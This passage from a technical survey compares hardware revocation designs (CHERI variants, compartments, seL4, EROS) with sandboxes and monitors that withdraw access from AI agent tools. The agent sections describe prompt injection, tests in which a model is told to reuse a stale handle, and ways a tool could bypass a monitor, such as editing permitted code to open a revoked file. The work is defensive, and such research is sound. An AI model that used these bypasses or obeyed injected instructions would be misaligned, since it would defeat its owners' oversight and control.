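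The server results are less favorable. PostgreSQL lost 13.8 percent of its throughput, more than twice as much as with PICASSO but less than the 23.1 percent with Cornucopia. gRPC lost 16.7 percent, slightly more than with Cornucopia, although its 99th-percentile latency rose by only 23 percent. SQLite needed about 90 percent more memory than without protection.

In 1,214 Juliet tests, FRESCO caught all the errors without a false alarm. It also stopped a demonstration attack by Microsoft that used a stale stack pointer to take over a JavaScript engine. It can't detect a pointer to a variable whose block of code has ended while the function is still running, because all the variables in one call share an identifier.

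### A lookup after all

| Design | What the processor checks | Where it is | Freed memory reusable | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERIoT | One bit per 8 bytes of heap, at each capability load | Table in on-chip memory | After a sweep | Small embedded processors |
| PICASSO | One bit per identifier, at each heap access | One table per process | At once | FPGA, one core |
| PoisonCap | Poison and its bounds, at each access | In the freed memory | After a sweep | FPGA, two cores |
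| CHERI-D | An 8-bit number, at each access | Beside the object or in its page | At once, up to 254 times | FPGA, one core |
| CHERI-D Reincarnate | An 8-bit number, at each access | Beside the object or in its page | At once, with rare exceptions | FPGA, two cores |
| FRESCO | One bit per identifier, at each heap access and some stack accesses | One table per segment | At once | FPGA |

Most of these designs bring back a limited form of the lookup that CHERI had avoided. *Scaling CHERI Use After Free Protection to Millions of Allocations* (Nyman and Gülmez, 2026) presents the sweep as a tradeoff of avoiding this indirection. PICASSO's designers conclude that rejecting indirection outright was a mistake, and the measurements support them, at least for programs that free a lot of memory. The lookup stays fast because it fetches only a bit or a byte, and a small buffer usually holds it. PoisonCap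 avoids the separate lookup by inspecting memory that the processor was going to fetch anyway.

The Ericsson and Cambridge groups disagree about where to keep the extra information. A central table has a fixed size and handles objects of any length, but the processor must translate another address to reach it, and several cores have to share it. A number stored beside the object travels through the caches with the object's data, but the allocator has to find room for it, and the original CHERI-D could do this only for small objects. Reincarnate removes much of this drawback, so it currently looks like the stronger design for large machines, although the evidence comes from a draft by its own designers.

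All of these checks revoke access to an object for every holder. Copies of a capability carry the same identifier or number, so the processor can't distinguish one holder from another. PICASSO could perhaps revoke access for only some holders, because its identifiers belong to capabilities and not to memory. An allocator might issue two capabilities for the same object with different identifiers and later retract only one, but the prototype assigns a single identifier to each allocation.

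### How far to trust the comparisons

The published percentages are hard to compare across papers, because each team measured its own baseline:

| Design | SPEC slowdown | Cornucopia, same tests | SQLite slowdown | Cornucopia, same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICASSO | 5% | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| CHERI-D | 1.6% | 13.3% | 6% | 7% |
| CHERI-D Reincarnate | 1.7–3.2% | – | 0.7–1.2% | 4.3% |
| FRESCO | 4% | 11% | 10% | 11% |

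Cornucopia's slowdown on SQLite ranges from 4.3 to 11 percent, a wider gap than the one between some of the designs. On omnetpp, *PICASSO* reports a 268 percent slowdown for Cornucopia, but Wang and colleagues measured 104.6 percent. Both runs used a single core and made 2,792 sweeps.

The choice of input also exaggerates the benefit. Because FPGAs are so slow, the researchers mostly used SPEC's smaller "train" inputs. With the full-sized input, omnetpp makes twice as many allocations but needs only 608 sweeps under Cornucopia. On Morello, with two cores and the speed of a real chip, Cornucopia Reloaded slowed omnetpp by 23.1 percent, so the new designs would have less to gain there.

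Clock speed is another uncertainty. A trip to main memory takes far fewer clock cycles at 25 MHz than at 2.5 GHz, so on a fast chip both a lookup that misses the buffer and a sweep would waste more cycles. Which effect is larger can't be determined from the FPGA results.

CHERIoT is the only one of the six close to commercial use. Amar et al. (2025), who describe its operating system, expected commercial chips, and in 2026 Gülmez and colleagues wrote that these were starting to appear. No chip yet contains any of the others. They also need bits in the capability format, 21 for PICASSO, 17 for Reincarnate and 15 for the original CHERI-D, so a processor with 128-bit capabilities is unlikely to have room for more than one.

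## Can CHERI take back memory that one compartment has lent to another?

CHERI has no operation that ends a loan of memory while the lender keeps its own access. A program can approximate this by lending something it can destroy without harm, such as a copy, or by limiting what the borrower can do with the pointer. CHERIoT supports such limits well, but only for loans that last no longer than one function call.

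A compartment is a part of a program that can use only the capabilities it holds. Compartments in one process share an address space, so one can lend memory to another by passing it a pointer. In *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI*, Gao, Baldwin and colleagues put each library in its own compartment, which gives a large application such as Chromium more than 500 compartments per process. They list easy lending as a benefit of a single address space.

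### Why ending a loan is harder than freeing memory

Suppose a mail program keeps a message in a 4,096-byte heap buffer and passes a pointer to a parser library in another compartment. The parser finds the attachments, saves a copy of the pointer in a global variable, gives another copy to a logging library, and returns. Both copies should now stop working, but the mail program still needs its own pointer to display the message.

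When an allocator frees a buffer, every pointer to it held outside the allocator must be disabled, so a sweep doesn't need to tell them apart. To take back lent memory, a compartment must disable the borrower's pointers and keep its own, but a sweep disables both if they are identical.

The mail program would need recursive revocation to remove only the parser's branch of copies. This takes extra software because CHERI doesn't record which capability was derived from which. Filardo and colleagues point out that a system with recursive revocation can also reuse memory safely, because the allocator can revoke the capability it first handed out and everything derived from it. But being able to revoke a whole allocation doesn't help to find one branch within it. Some languages avoid the problem by forbidding copies of certain references, as Rust does for those that allow changes, but programs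 can copy CHERI capabilities freely.

*Capstone* (2023), a proposal for a different capability architecture, concludes that CHERI-style capabilities allow only irrevocable delegation, because software can't make sure that a borrower has kept no copy. For the same reason, a lender can't be sure that it has the memory to itself again. This conclusion holds for a plain pointer lent to a hostile borrower, but not for everything software can build with CHERI.

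A pointer's bounds can sometimes make up for the missing record. If the mail program held back the first 16 bytes of the buffer and lent the rest, the lower bound of the parser's pointer would be 16 bytes above that of the mail program's pointer. Marking only the lent part in the bitmap would then disable the parser's copies but leave the mail program's pointer to the whole buffer working. On CheriBSD an ordinary program can't do this, because marking the bitmap requires a permission that malloc removes from the pointers it gives out. PoisonCap makes a similar distinction in hardware, but it overwrites the memory, so the message would be lost.

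### Lend a copy and free it

The mail program can copy the message into a second buffer, lend the parser that buffer, and free it when the parser returns. The parser's pointer and the logging library's pointer then stop working at the next sweep. On CHERIoT, they stop working as soon as a library tries to load them from memory. The parser needs no changes because it still receives an ordinary pointer.

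Waiting for a sweep does less harm with a copy than with the original buffer. Until the sweep, the stale pointers lead to an old copy that the parser could have read during the call, and later changes to the message don't appear in it.

The copies also cause extra sweeps, because they go into quarantine when the program frees them. If the program's heap averages 100 megabytes and a sweep starts when a quarter of that is in quarantine, 4,096-byte copies add one sweep for about every 6,100 messages. A program that lent 25-megabyte images this way would cause a sweep with every loan.

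If the parser is supposed to change the message, the mail program has to copy the changes back. The buffer may also contain pointers to other objects. Copying the buffer copies those pointers, and freeing the copy doesn't revoke them. To keep the parser from obtaining them, the mail program can lend it a pointer that lacks the permission to load capabilities. The parser can then read the buffer only as plain data.

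### Lend a handle

Sealing turns a capability into a token that its holder can copy and pass on but can't use or change. Only a program with the matching key can unseal it. The mail program can use sealing to keep a table of loans:

1. It writes a pointer to the message into a new row of the table and seals a capability for that row.
2. It gives the sealed capability to the parser as a handle.
3. To read part of the message, the parser calls the mail program with the handle and a position. The mail program unseals the handle, looks up the row and returns the bytes.
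4. To end the loan, the mail program clears the row. The parser's handle and any copies of it now lead to an empty row.

This is the same arrangement as Redell's caretaker, or an EROS wrapper built in software. The mail program can end the loan at any moment, even while the parser is running, and can cut off one borrower at a time if each borrower has its own row in the table. UNIX programs use open files in much the same way, through numbers that refer to a table in the kernel.

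Somebody now has to rewrite the parser to call another compartment for every read. Restricting a handle also takes a little more work. Chisnall writes in the *CHERIoT Programmers' Guide* that removing a permission takes about a dozen instructions for a CHERIoT handle and one for an ordinary capability. CHERIoT has almost 4.3 billion sealing keys for these handles and never reuses one, so a 20 MHz processor that did nothing but allocate keys could use them all up in about a day. It therefore makes sense for a program to use one key for all its loans and a separate row for each loan.

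Reusing rows causes the same problem as reusing slots. If the mail program puts another message in a row while the parser still has an old handle for that row, the parser can read the new message. One solution is to allocate each row on the heap and free it after clearing it. The allocator then won't reuse the row's memory until a sweep has disabled the old handles.

A handle protects the message only if the mail program never gives the parser a real pointer. If it does so to save time, the parser can keep the pointer, just as a client could keep a file capability it received through an EROS wrapper.

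### Lend for the length of one call

Some CHERI permissions limit where a program can store a capability. CHERIoT's documentation describes three that matter for loans:

- A program can store a capability with the *global* permission anywhere that accepts capabilities.
- It can store a capability without that permission only through a pointer that has the *store-local* permission.
- If a pointer lacks the *load-global* permission, any capability that a program loads through it loses both its global and its load-global permission.

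If the mail program removes the global permission from the pointer it lends, the parser can store the pointer only through a capability that has the store-local permission, which CHERIoT's operating system gives only to stacks. The parser can therefore keep the pointer in registers or on the stack, but not in a global variable or on the heap. The system clears registers and stack memory when control passes between compartments, so the parser can't keep a copy after it returns.

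The parser can still pass the pointer to the logging library, which is under the same restriction and must return before the parser does. By the time the mail program continues, every copy along the chain is gone. This has the effect of recursive revocation without any record of which compartments passed the pointer on.

Removing only the global permission gives a "shallow" guarantee, because the parser may still keep pointers it finds inside the buffer. Removing load-global as well makes the guarantee "deep", so the parser cannot keep any pointer it reaches through the buffer.

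CHERIoT uses this method to lend the right to allocate memory. Its message-queue service has no memory of its own, so a caller lends it a capability to allocate from the caller's quota. In Chisnall's example, the caller first removes the capability's global permission and its right to free everything in the quota at once. The service can then allocate memory during the call but not afterward.

These permissions add almost no work, but they suit only some borrowers. A parser that builds a lasting tree of pointers into the message would have to store positions instead. The lender also can't use the permissions to end a loan early, so a parser that never returns keeps its access.

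Full-size CHERI has had similar permissions. *cheri perm*, a set of personal notes on old CheriBSD code, lists both global and store-local, but it puts store-local among the ordinary data permissions, so removing the global permission apparently would not have stopped a pointer from being stored on the heap. CheriBSD can also give each compartment its own stack, where a copy might remain after the call unless something erased it. The guarantee on CHERIoT therefore depends on its operating system as well as on the permission bits.

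### End the borrower's compartment

The mail program could also discard everything the parser has, including its global variables and heap objects. On CHERIoT, a compartment's error handler can reset the compartment when its code faults, and a single call can free all the memory allocated with a particular allocation capability. Cleaning up is easier if the parser has an allocation capability that no other compartment uses.

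The error handler is part of the compartment it resets, though, so this works better for a crashed parser than for a hostile one. A reset also discards any work the parser was doing for other callers. It doesn't remove the logging library's copy of the pointer, just as destroying a space bank in EROS doesn't remove capabilities held in other banks.

If the parser runs in a separate process, the kernel can kill that process and discard all its memory without the parser's cooperation. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) notes that each sandbox then needs its own process, and that processes share memory in whole pages, which is wasteful when the borrower needs only a few bytes. Compartments within one process avoid both problems.

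### Who can free a shared object on CHERIoT

CHERIoT compartments share one heap. To allocate memory, a compartment presents an allocation capability, which carries a quota. To free an object, it has to present the same allocation capability, so the parser can't free the mail program's buffer.

The mail program can free the buffer at any time, even while the parser is using it. The parser may then fault, so a malicious lender could crash it by freeing the buffer. To protect itself, the parser can place a claim on the buffer. The buffer then survives until the parser releases its claim, even if the mail program frees it first.

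A claim therefore lets the borrower decide when the loan ends, but the buffer counts toward the borrower's quota while the claim lasts. This fits Shapiro's view that whoever wants storage to stay allocated should supply it.

A thread can also make a lighter kind of claim, on up to two objects, for brief operations such as copying data between two buffers. The claim lasts until the thread next calls another compartment, and the allocator delays freeing the objects until then.

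A lender can prevent the borrower from placing a lasting claim on the memory. Chisnall explains that placing such a claim requires an allocation capability with enough quota left, so a parser without that capability can't do it. The lender can also rule out claims by removing the global permission from the pointer it lends. The firmware build produces a report of how much memory each compartment may allocate, so developers can check these limits in advance.

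A service can seal an object that it allocates from a caller's quota. Freeing the object then requires both the caller's allocation capability and the service's key, so the caller can't free it while the service is using it.

CHERIoT developers can also let several compartments share objects outside the heap, with different permissions for each compartment. The revocation bitmap covers only the heap, so the allocator can't revoke pointers to these objects.

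### What a sweep can't reach

A sweep finds only capabilities, but a program refers to an open file by a file descriptor, which is an ordinary integer. If the parser knows the descriptor for the message file and can make system calls, it can still read the file after losing the buffer. Closing the descriptor stops this immediately, but the mail program loses it too, because descriptors belong to the whole process.

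A sweep also covers only one process. If the mail program's process copies itself during the loan, the new process has its own copies of the pointers, and sweeping the original process doesn't remove them. If the two processes share the buffer's memory, the new one may still see changes to the message.

Devices such as network cards can read and write memory directly, using addresses supplied by a driver. These addresses are usually plain numbers without validity tags, so a sweep ignores them. Before anyone reuses the memory, the driver must stop the transfer or the operating system must withdraw the device's access. CHERIoT's build report at least lists which compartments can control each device.

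### How strong are the compartments?

Ending a loan achieves little if the borrower can find another capability for the same memory. Guzairov and colleagues tested this on Morello boards. They assumed that an attacker was already running code inside one library, for example because its supplier had been compromised, and could call ordinary functions in the standard C library. They excluded attacks that make system calls directly.

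The researchers started from capabilities that the library could already reach and followed them to others. They found four weaknesses:

| Weakness | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with its protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities left on a shared stack | Exploitable | Separate stacks prevent it |
| Overly broad capabilities exposed by the dynamic linker, which loads libraries | Exploitable | Exploitable |
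| Capabilities left in freed heap memory | Exploitable | Exploitable |
| Pointers that the library kept after freeing memory | Exploitable | Revocation prevents it |

Revocation worked against the pointers the library had kept, but the library could still escape its compartment on CheriBSD in other ways. In a demonstration, it read a private key belonging to the main program.

Two of the weaknesses affect the methods for ending a loan. On Morello Linux, an example program sealed a secret but left the unsealing key on the stack, where the hostile library found it. A lender that relies on a sealed handle must therefore keep the key out of the borrower's reach. A lender should also erase any pointers in a buffer before freeing it, unless the allocator always supplies cleared memory, as CHERIoT's does.

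Some test conditions made the demonstrated attacks easier. The heap test gave the library the address of freed memory that contained sensitive data, and the private key was stored as text with a recognizable heading. Guzairov and colleagues considered the heap attacks less useful than the others. They blame operating systems, compilers and linkers, not CHERI's architecture, and recommend sealing the linker's internal records and erasing freed memory. They acknowledge that the compartments are still under development, and CheriBSD's *compartmentalization* manual page calls the feature a prototype.

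A different kind of attack changes the hardware's state. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a master's thesis at KTH and Ericsson, used an emulator to flip chosen bits and skip chosen checks. One or two precisely placed faults defeated CHERI's protections in each of four attacks, including a use after free. Revocation works only if the revocation bitmap is intact, so if a fault clears the bit for a freed object, a sweep can leave a stale pointer working.

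An emulator can hit exactly the right bit at the right moment, so Schreyer treats these counts as lower bounds for a real attack. Schreyer didn't test compartments, which might still contain an attacker after a successful fault. CHERI's designers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the architecture's guarantees, much as seL4's proofs assume working hardware. Schreyer argues that the risk still matters for devices that attackers can physically access, and that software can sometimes cause such faults remotely. The proposed defenses include error-correcting memory for capabilities and integrity checks on the revocation bitmap.

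## How do sandboxes for agent tools take back access today?

Sandboxes for agent tools take back access mostly by ending the tool's process. A sandbox on an ordinary operating system can stop a running tool from opening more files or connections, but files the tool already has open usually stay usable. Several proposals from 2026 add revocable permissions in software above the operating system, but these cover only the actions that pass through that software.

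An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web client. The model chooses each call, and an ordinary program performs it. Some of these programs run code that nobody has reviewed. An attacker can also mislead the model by hiding instructions in a web page or file it reads, which is called prompt injection. So an owner may want to withdraw a tool's access during a task.

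### What a tool holds

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update a JavaScript project and run its tests. The agent first installs packages with npm, a package manager. By the end of that step, its tools may hold all of the following:

| What the tool holds | Example | What ends it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open files | The project's settings file | Closing the file or ending the process | Copies of the descriptor in other processes |
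| Network connections | A link to the package registry | Closing the connection or ending the process | Requests the server has already accepted |
| Memory | File contents, memory shared with another program | Ending the process | Data the tool has passed on |
| Child processes | A test server in the background | Ending every process in the sandbox | Jobs that another service runs for the tool |
| Credentials | A token for a code-hosting site | Revoking the token at the site | Other tokens obtained with it |

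Credentials are the hardest kind of access to take back because they are plain data. A copy of a token works from any machine, even after the process that first had the token ends.

Work on other machines can continue after the token is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with a provider. Its controller cancels the task, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and act on the reservation. Cancellation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't prevent this, because it is only a request for the other side to stop.

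Zhu and Wang propose that each service block further actions under the revoked grant, and that a coordinator account for every message still in transit. If a service can't supply the evidence, the coordinator reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success. Like Redell's program D, a remote worker with a separate grant from somebody else can continue under that grant. In tests without real providers, an already scheduled action went ahead in all three runs that only canceled the task or stopped new grants, but failed in both runs that added a barrier at the receiving service.

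### Why access outlasts the step that needed it

Sandboxes usually allow more access than a step needs because somebody has to write the policy before the agent decides what to do. Installing packages requires network access and permission to write to the project's package folder, but the tests that follow should have neither. A single policy for the whole task has to allow whatever the most demanding step needs. Credentials have the same problem because they often stay valid for an entire session.

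*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title to mean temporary access that remains available after the reason for granting it has gone. Leaving this access in place has no visible effect while things go well, but removing it too early can make the task fail.

### What Sandlock can withdraw from a running tool

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for the short commands that agents run. The sandbox doesn't need administrator rights. It divides its work between the kernel and a supervisor program. The kernel uses a feature called Landlock to enforce rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. When a rule depends on what the command does, the kernel pauses the command's system call and the supervisor decides.

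The application that runs the agent can tighten the policy during a run. For example, it might remove network access and block a folder once the install step starts the test program. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to detect such a transition, because hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it.

Tightening the policy doesn't reliably cut off access to files that are already open. Linux checks permission when a program opens a file and gives it a file descriptor for later use. Landlock's file rights also stay attached to the descriptor, even if the program passes it to a process outside the sandbox. Sandlock's supervisor intercepts calls that open files, but the published list of intercepted calls doesn't include ordinary reads and writes. A tool that opened a file before the application blocked its folder can therefore probably keep using it. Descriptors can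 also stay open when a process switches to a new program, which is the moment the application would be waiting for.

The sandbox's control over an open network connection depends on how the policy is written. If the policy names only ports, the kernel checks each connection when it begins and the supervisor never sees the traffic. If it names particular hosts, the supervisor also handles calls that send data, so it could refuse to send more over an existing connection. Wang and Zheng don't say whether it does, and the list of calls it handles includes none for receiving data. If the policy has rules for web requests, a local proxy reads each request before forwarding it. The proxy sits between the tool and the server much like an EROS wrapper, so it is the most promising place to cut off an open connection. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the tool trusts a certificate from the sandbox.

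The dependable way to take back access is to end the process and run the next step in a new one with fewer permissions. Sandlock can connect such steps with pipes. In one example, a command that can read a private folder sends a file's contents to a second command that can't read the folder. The second command gets the data it needs but has no descriptor for anything else in the folder.

Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until it exits. If the owner ends the command early, Sandlock can discard those changes, which revoking access alone wouldn't do. It can't recall anything the command has sent over the network.

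### What Sandlock costs

Ending a process for every step is practical only if starting another is quick. Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command on a six-core AMD workstation. The same command took roughly 44 times as long in Docker, a widely used container system.

Once running, the Redis database handled 75,200 writes per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it. The 99th-percentile response times were 0.51 and 0.49 milliseconds. In Docker, Redis reached about 76 percent of its unrestricted throughput. But the Redis test used Sandlock's default rules, which the kernel mostly enforces without the supervisor. When the supervisor handled each message, a short network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds is a lot for a local database but hardly noticeable in a request to a language model, which can take seconds.

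Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock blocks what it should, and it passed them all. None of the checks took away access that a program was already using.

### gVisor and credentials outside the sandbox

gVisor takes a different approach to isolation. It reimplements a large part of Linux in an ordinary program, so a tool's system calls go to gVisor instead of directly to the host's kernel. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, demonstrate it with three agents, their web browsers and the language models themselves, all in gVisor sandboxes.

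Perot and Chen don't describe gVisor checking each read against a changed policy, though it seems well placed to do so because it handles file operations itself. When they change which tools one of the agents may use, they restart its container. gVisor sandboxes start and stop in milliseconds, so a restart is a reasonable way to remove access here too. The choice of what to remove and when has to be made outside gVisor, which is why Perot and Chen call gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient."

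They recommend keeping the program that sets policy outside the agent's sandbox, along with any sensitive credentials. IronClaw, another agent system, already keeps API keys outside the sandbox and adds them to outgoing requests. The tool can use a service without having the key, and the owner can end its access by no longer adding the key. This applies Redell's caretaker to agent tools. The demonstration, however, puts a GitHub token in a settings file inside one agent's sandbox, and restarting that sandbox wouldn't invalidate a copy of the token.

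### PORTICO: access for one part of a task

Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. Someone writes a contract for each task, which lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what ends each temporary grant and what is always forbidden. In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to two source files:

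1. At the start, the agent can edit `api.py`, read and edit its test file, and run the test. The contract lets it request `serialization.py` but never a file of packaging notes.
2. The agent requests `serialization.py`. The monitor finds the matching rule and supplies handles for that file and its test. Nothing has touched the file yet.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through its handle.
4. The test passes. The monitor closes the grant and removes the handles from the choices it shows the model.
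5. If the model tries an old handle that it still remembers, the monitor refuses before the tool does anything.

A handle is only a reference to a record that the monitor keeps, like the mail program's table of loans. The model can't end or extend a grant by writing that it has finished. The monitor accepts only trusted events, such as a passing test that it started itself or a decision by a person. After a grant closes, the agent needs a new trusted event before it can get the file again.

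The main tests ran each task five times with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. There were 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources nearby, 37 tasks that often required extra access partway through, and 14 tasks with hostile or misleading material in the agent's context.

| Result | Full access | Fixed allowlist | PORTICO without grants | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden action, first group | 100% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
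| Tasks completed, second group | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Runs that stayed within the contract, second group | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that stayed within the contract, third group | 69% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as forbidden, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. The 21 percent figure is more informative because it shows how much work an agent fails to do if it can never get more access than it started with.

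To test revocation separately, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had closed, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, involving file changes, changes to a Git repository and network requests, a live model used a handle properly once and then received a malicious instruction to reuse it. All six harmful actions succeeded without revocation, and none did with PORTICO.

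A version that can't revoke was bound to fail these tests, so they confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works, but they don't show how often real agents misuse old access. Santos-Grueiro also describes the cases as targeted checks, not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

Removing old handles from the model's view had less consistent effects. In one set of tests, the monitor blocked 67 attempts with PORTICO and 84 when the model could still see a broad list of options. In another set, it blocked 48 with PORTICO and 39 with the broad list. Neither arrangement let a forbidden action through, so the protection comes from checking the handle at each call.

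Revoking access early made some tasks fail. In a supplementary set of 42 runs on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too soon or gave the agent no way to renew it, and some models didn't request access again. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write a good contract, and that time may determine whether anyone uses the method outside a laboratory.

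### Agent libOS: check again just before acting

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a larger system that runs agents and keeps their permissions, memory and history in a database. Before an agent does something outside the system, such as pushing code to a server, the runtime records the intended action and reserves the permission for it. It checks the permission again immediately before making the call. If the owner revokes access between the two steps, the call doesn't happen. If the runtime crashes after making the call, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't automatically try again.

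Agent libOS also avoids a weakness of KeyKOS, where restarting from a snapshot could undo a revocation. When Agent libOS starts a new agent from a saved state, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that the owner has since revoked. gVisor can save and restore sandboxes too, so an agent system built on it would need a similar check.

In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS performed 119 actions, all of them authorized, and blocked nothing it should have allowed. A simple wrapper around the same tools let through 20 unauthorized actions out of 29. The scripts fixed every action in advance, so these tasks test the runtime and provide little evidence of how a model would behave. In 12 longer tasks with one real model, Zhang found no safety failures. There is no measurement of how much the repeated checks slow an agent down.

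### AgentCap: permissions that expire

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives an agent a signed token for each action it proposes. Each token specifies the agent, the action, the resource, an expiry time and the number of uses allowed. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds. Most permissions therefore end without anyone revoking them. A gateway in front of the tools verifies each token and rejects any that the system has revoked early.

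An agent can pass a weaker token to a helper agent. When the helper uses it, the gateway checks the whole chain back to the original token and refuses if any token in it has been revoked. This gives recursive revocation without a record like seL4's derivation tree, because each token carries its own ancestry, but it makes the check at each use longer. In the tests, verifying one token took a median of 80 microseconds, and verifying a chain of three delegations took 151.

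AgentCap also revokes tokens automatically when an agent behaves suspiciously. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every anomaly, including a refused request, reduces the score by 30 percent. After two anomalies the score is 0.392 and the agent loses permission to change anything. After three it is 0.274, and the system revokes everything and isolates the agent. Each normal action closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so after a single anomaly, an agent would need 79 normal actions to get another payment token. An attacker could probably shut down an honest agent by provoking a few refused requests.

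On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt-injection attacks, AgentCap reduced successful attacks from 45.6 to 5.1 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. These figures are for AgentCap as a whole, and much of the benefit may come from refusing to issue tokens rather than revoking them later. For example, AgentCap may refuse a token when the recipient of a payment appears only in an untrusted document.

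### When a tool goes around the monitor

| System | What enforces revocation | What a tool can do if it gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The Linux kernel and a supervisor | Anything the user's account allows |
| gVisor | gVisor, with a separate program to set policy | Attack the host's kernel directly |
| PORTICO | A monitor between the model and its tools | Anything the sandbox underneath allows |
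| Agent libOS | Its runtime and database, the Python interpreter and the host system | Anything the host account allows |
| AgentCap | A policy engine and a gateway | Use any tool it can reach without a token |

PORTICO, Agent libOS and AgentCap all assume that tools act only through them. This is plausible for a tool that sends an email, but much less plausible for a shell or anything else that runs code. In PORTICO's example, the agent can edit `api.py` and run its test throughout the task. Even after its grant for `serialization.py` closed, the agent could add a line to `api.py` that opens that file directly, and the monitor would probably detect only a permitted edit and a permitted test run. Zhang acknowledges a similar gap in Agent libOS, where a program with permission to run can start Git by itself and use the host account's full access.

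The monitor therefore needs a sandbox underneath, and both have to allow the same access. If the sandbox allows `serialization.py` for the whole task, any code the agent runs can still access the file after the monitor closes the grant. One solution would be to start every command in a new sandbox that allows only what the monitor permits at that moment. With Sandlock, that would add about 5 milliseconds per command. However, a test server left running from an earlier step would keep its old access until somebody stopped it.

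### Agent sandboxes on seL4 or CHERI

None of these five systems builds on seL4 or CHERI, which could revoke references that a running tool already holds. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It proposes an operating system in which an agent would declare what its task requires and receive only the matching operations, such as fetching data from a named site. The agent couldn't open files or network connections directly. A trusted layer outside the agent would issue and revoke the agent's tokens, and a gateway would keep its credentials.

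Zhao and colleagues cite KeyKOS, EROS and CHERI as forerunners, and seL4 as evidence that a small kernel's isolation can be proved. Their options for confining the agent include CHERI, WebAssembly and restricted native code, but they don't commit to any of them.

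## What would each system do when an agent's tool loses its access mid-task?

EROS, seL4 and CHERI can each cut off a tool and any helper it has shared its access with, but only if the supervising program planned for this before granting access. They differ most in how they revoke access to shared memory. EROS can revoke it for chosen programs, seL4 normally revokes it for every program that received a copy of the capability, and CHERI revokes it for the supervisor too. None of them undoes a request that a service has already accepted.

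Suppose an agent is converting a folder of old word-processor files to PDF. A supervisor starts a conversion tool and gives it access to a file service, a network service for fetching missing fonts, and a 64 MiB buffer that the file service also uses. The tool passes all three to a helper that renders images. Then the tool opens a document with hidden instructions and starts contacting an unfamiliar server, so the supervisor decides to revoke all the access it granted. At that moment, the file service is halfway through saving a finished PDF from the buffer.

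### On EROS

Before starting the tool, the supervisor makes a wrapper for each service and gives the tool capabilities only to the wrappers. If the supervisor's own access to a service already goes through a wrapper, it has to request another wrapper from that service, because EROS in 2005 didn't allow a wrapper in front of a wrapper.

For the buffer, the supervisor puts one extra node above the tool's view of the memory and another above the file service's view. The tool must be able to map memory through its node but not to read the capabilities inside. Otherwise it could take out the capability underneath and keep it.

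The supervisor withdraws access by destroying the two wrappers and the tool's extra node. Any program with a capability that controls those nodes could do the same. The helper's capabilities are copies of the tool's, so they fail too. The kernel removes the buffer from both programs' address spaces, but the file service still has its own node and can finish saving the PDF. The supervisor can then reuse the memory.

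The tool will still receive a reply to its request. Shapiro explained in 2004 that a resume capability depends on a separate number, the call count, which goes up each time a program makes a call. Destroying the wrapper doesn't change the tool's call count, so the file service can still answer. If the answer contains a capability for the new PDF, the tool gains access to that file. The supervisor can prevent this by destroying the tool's process or by using a file service that never returns capabilities.

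In EROS, a request still waiting for a busy service when the tool loses access should fail. The kernel completes its access checks before it commits to an operation, so it would find the wrapper gone when it tried the request again.

The supervisor might have more trouble with a helper that belongs to a different user. If a reference monitor replaced the wrapper with a new one at that boundary, as Shapiro suggested, destroying the tool's wrapper would not affect the helper's. The monitor would need to record the connection between the two wrappers and destroy both.

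A crash before the next snapshot could also restore the tool's access, so the supervisor should check after every restart that the revocation is still in effect. Shapiro, Smith and Farber gave EROS's recovery time as less than 30 seconds.

### On seL4

The supervisor needs the original badged capabilities for the two services, since it can't revoke the tool's access with a copy. The simplest arrangement is for the supervisor to create both endpoints at startup, mint a badged capability for each, and send copies to the tool.

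The supervisor can also make it harder for the tool to involve a helper. Grosvenor and Walker describe a weaker form of the grant right, grant-reply, which lets a program make calls and receive replies but not send capabilities. If the tool has only grant-reply on all its endpoints and shares no CNode with another program, it can't pass on its access.

The buffer takes more planning, because each holder needs a separate capability for each page. With 4 KiB pages, the buffer has 16,384 pages, and one holder's capabilities fill 512 KiB of slots. A receiver can accept only one new capability per message, so the tool would have to send 16,384 messages to share the whole buffer with its helper. With 2 MiB pages, the buffer has only 32 pages, and one holder's capabilities fill 1 KiB.

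In this case, the tool has shared everything. The supervisor, or another program with access to the same CNode, withdraws it as follows:

1. It suspends the tool and the helper, if it has capabilities for their threads, so that they can't act during the revocation.
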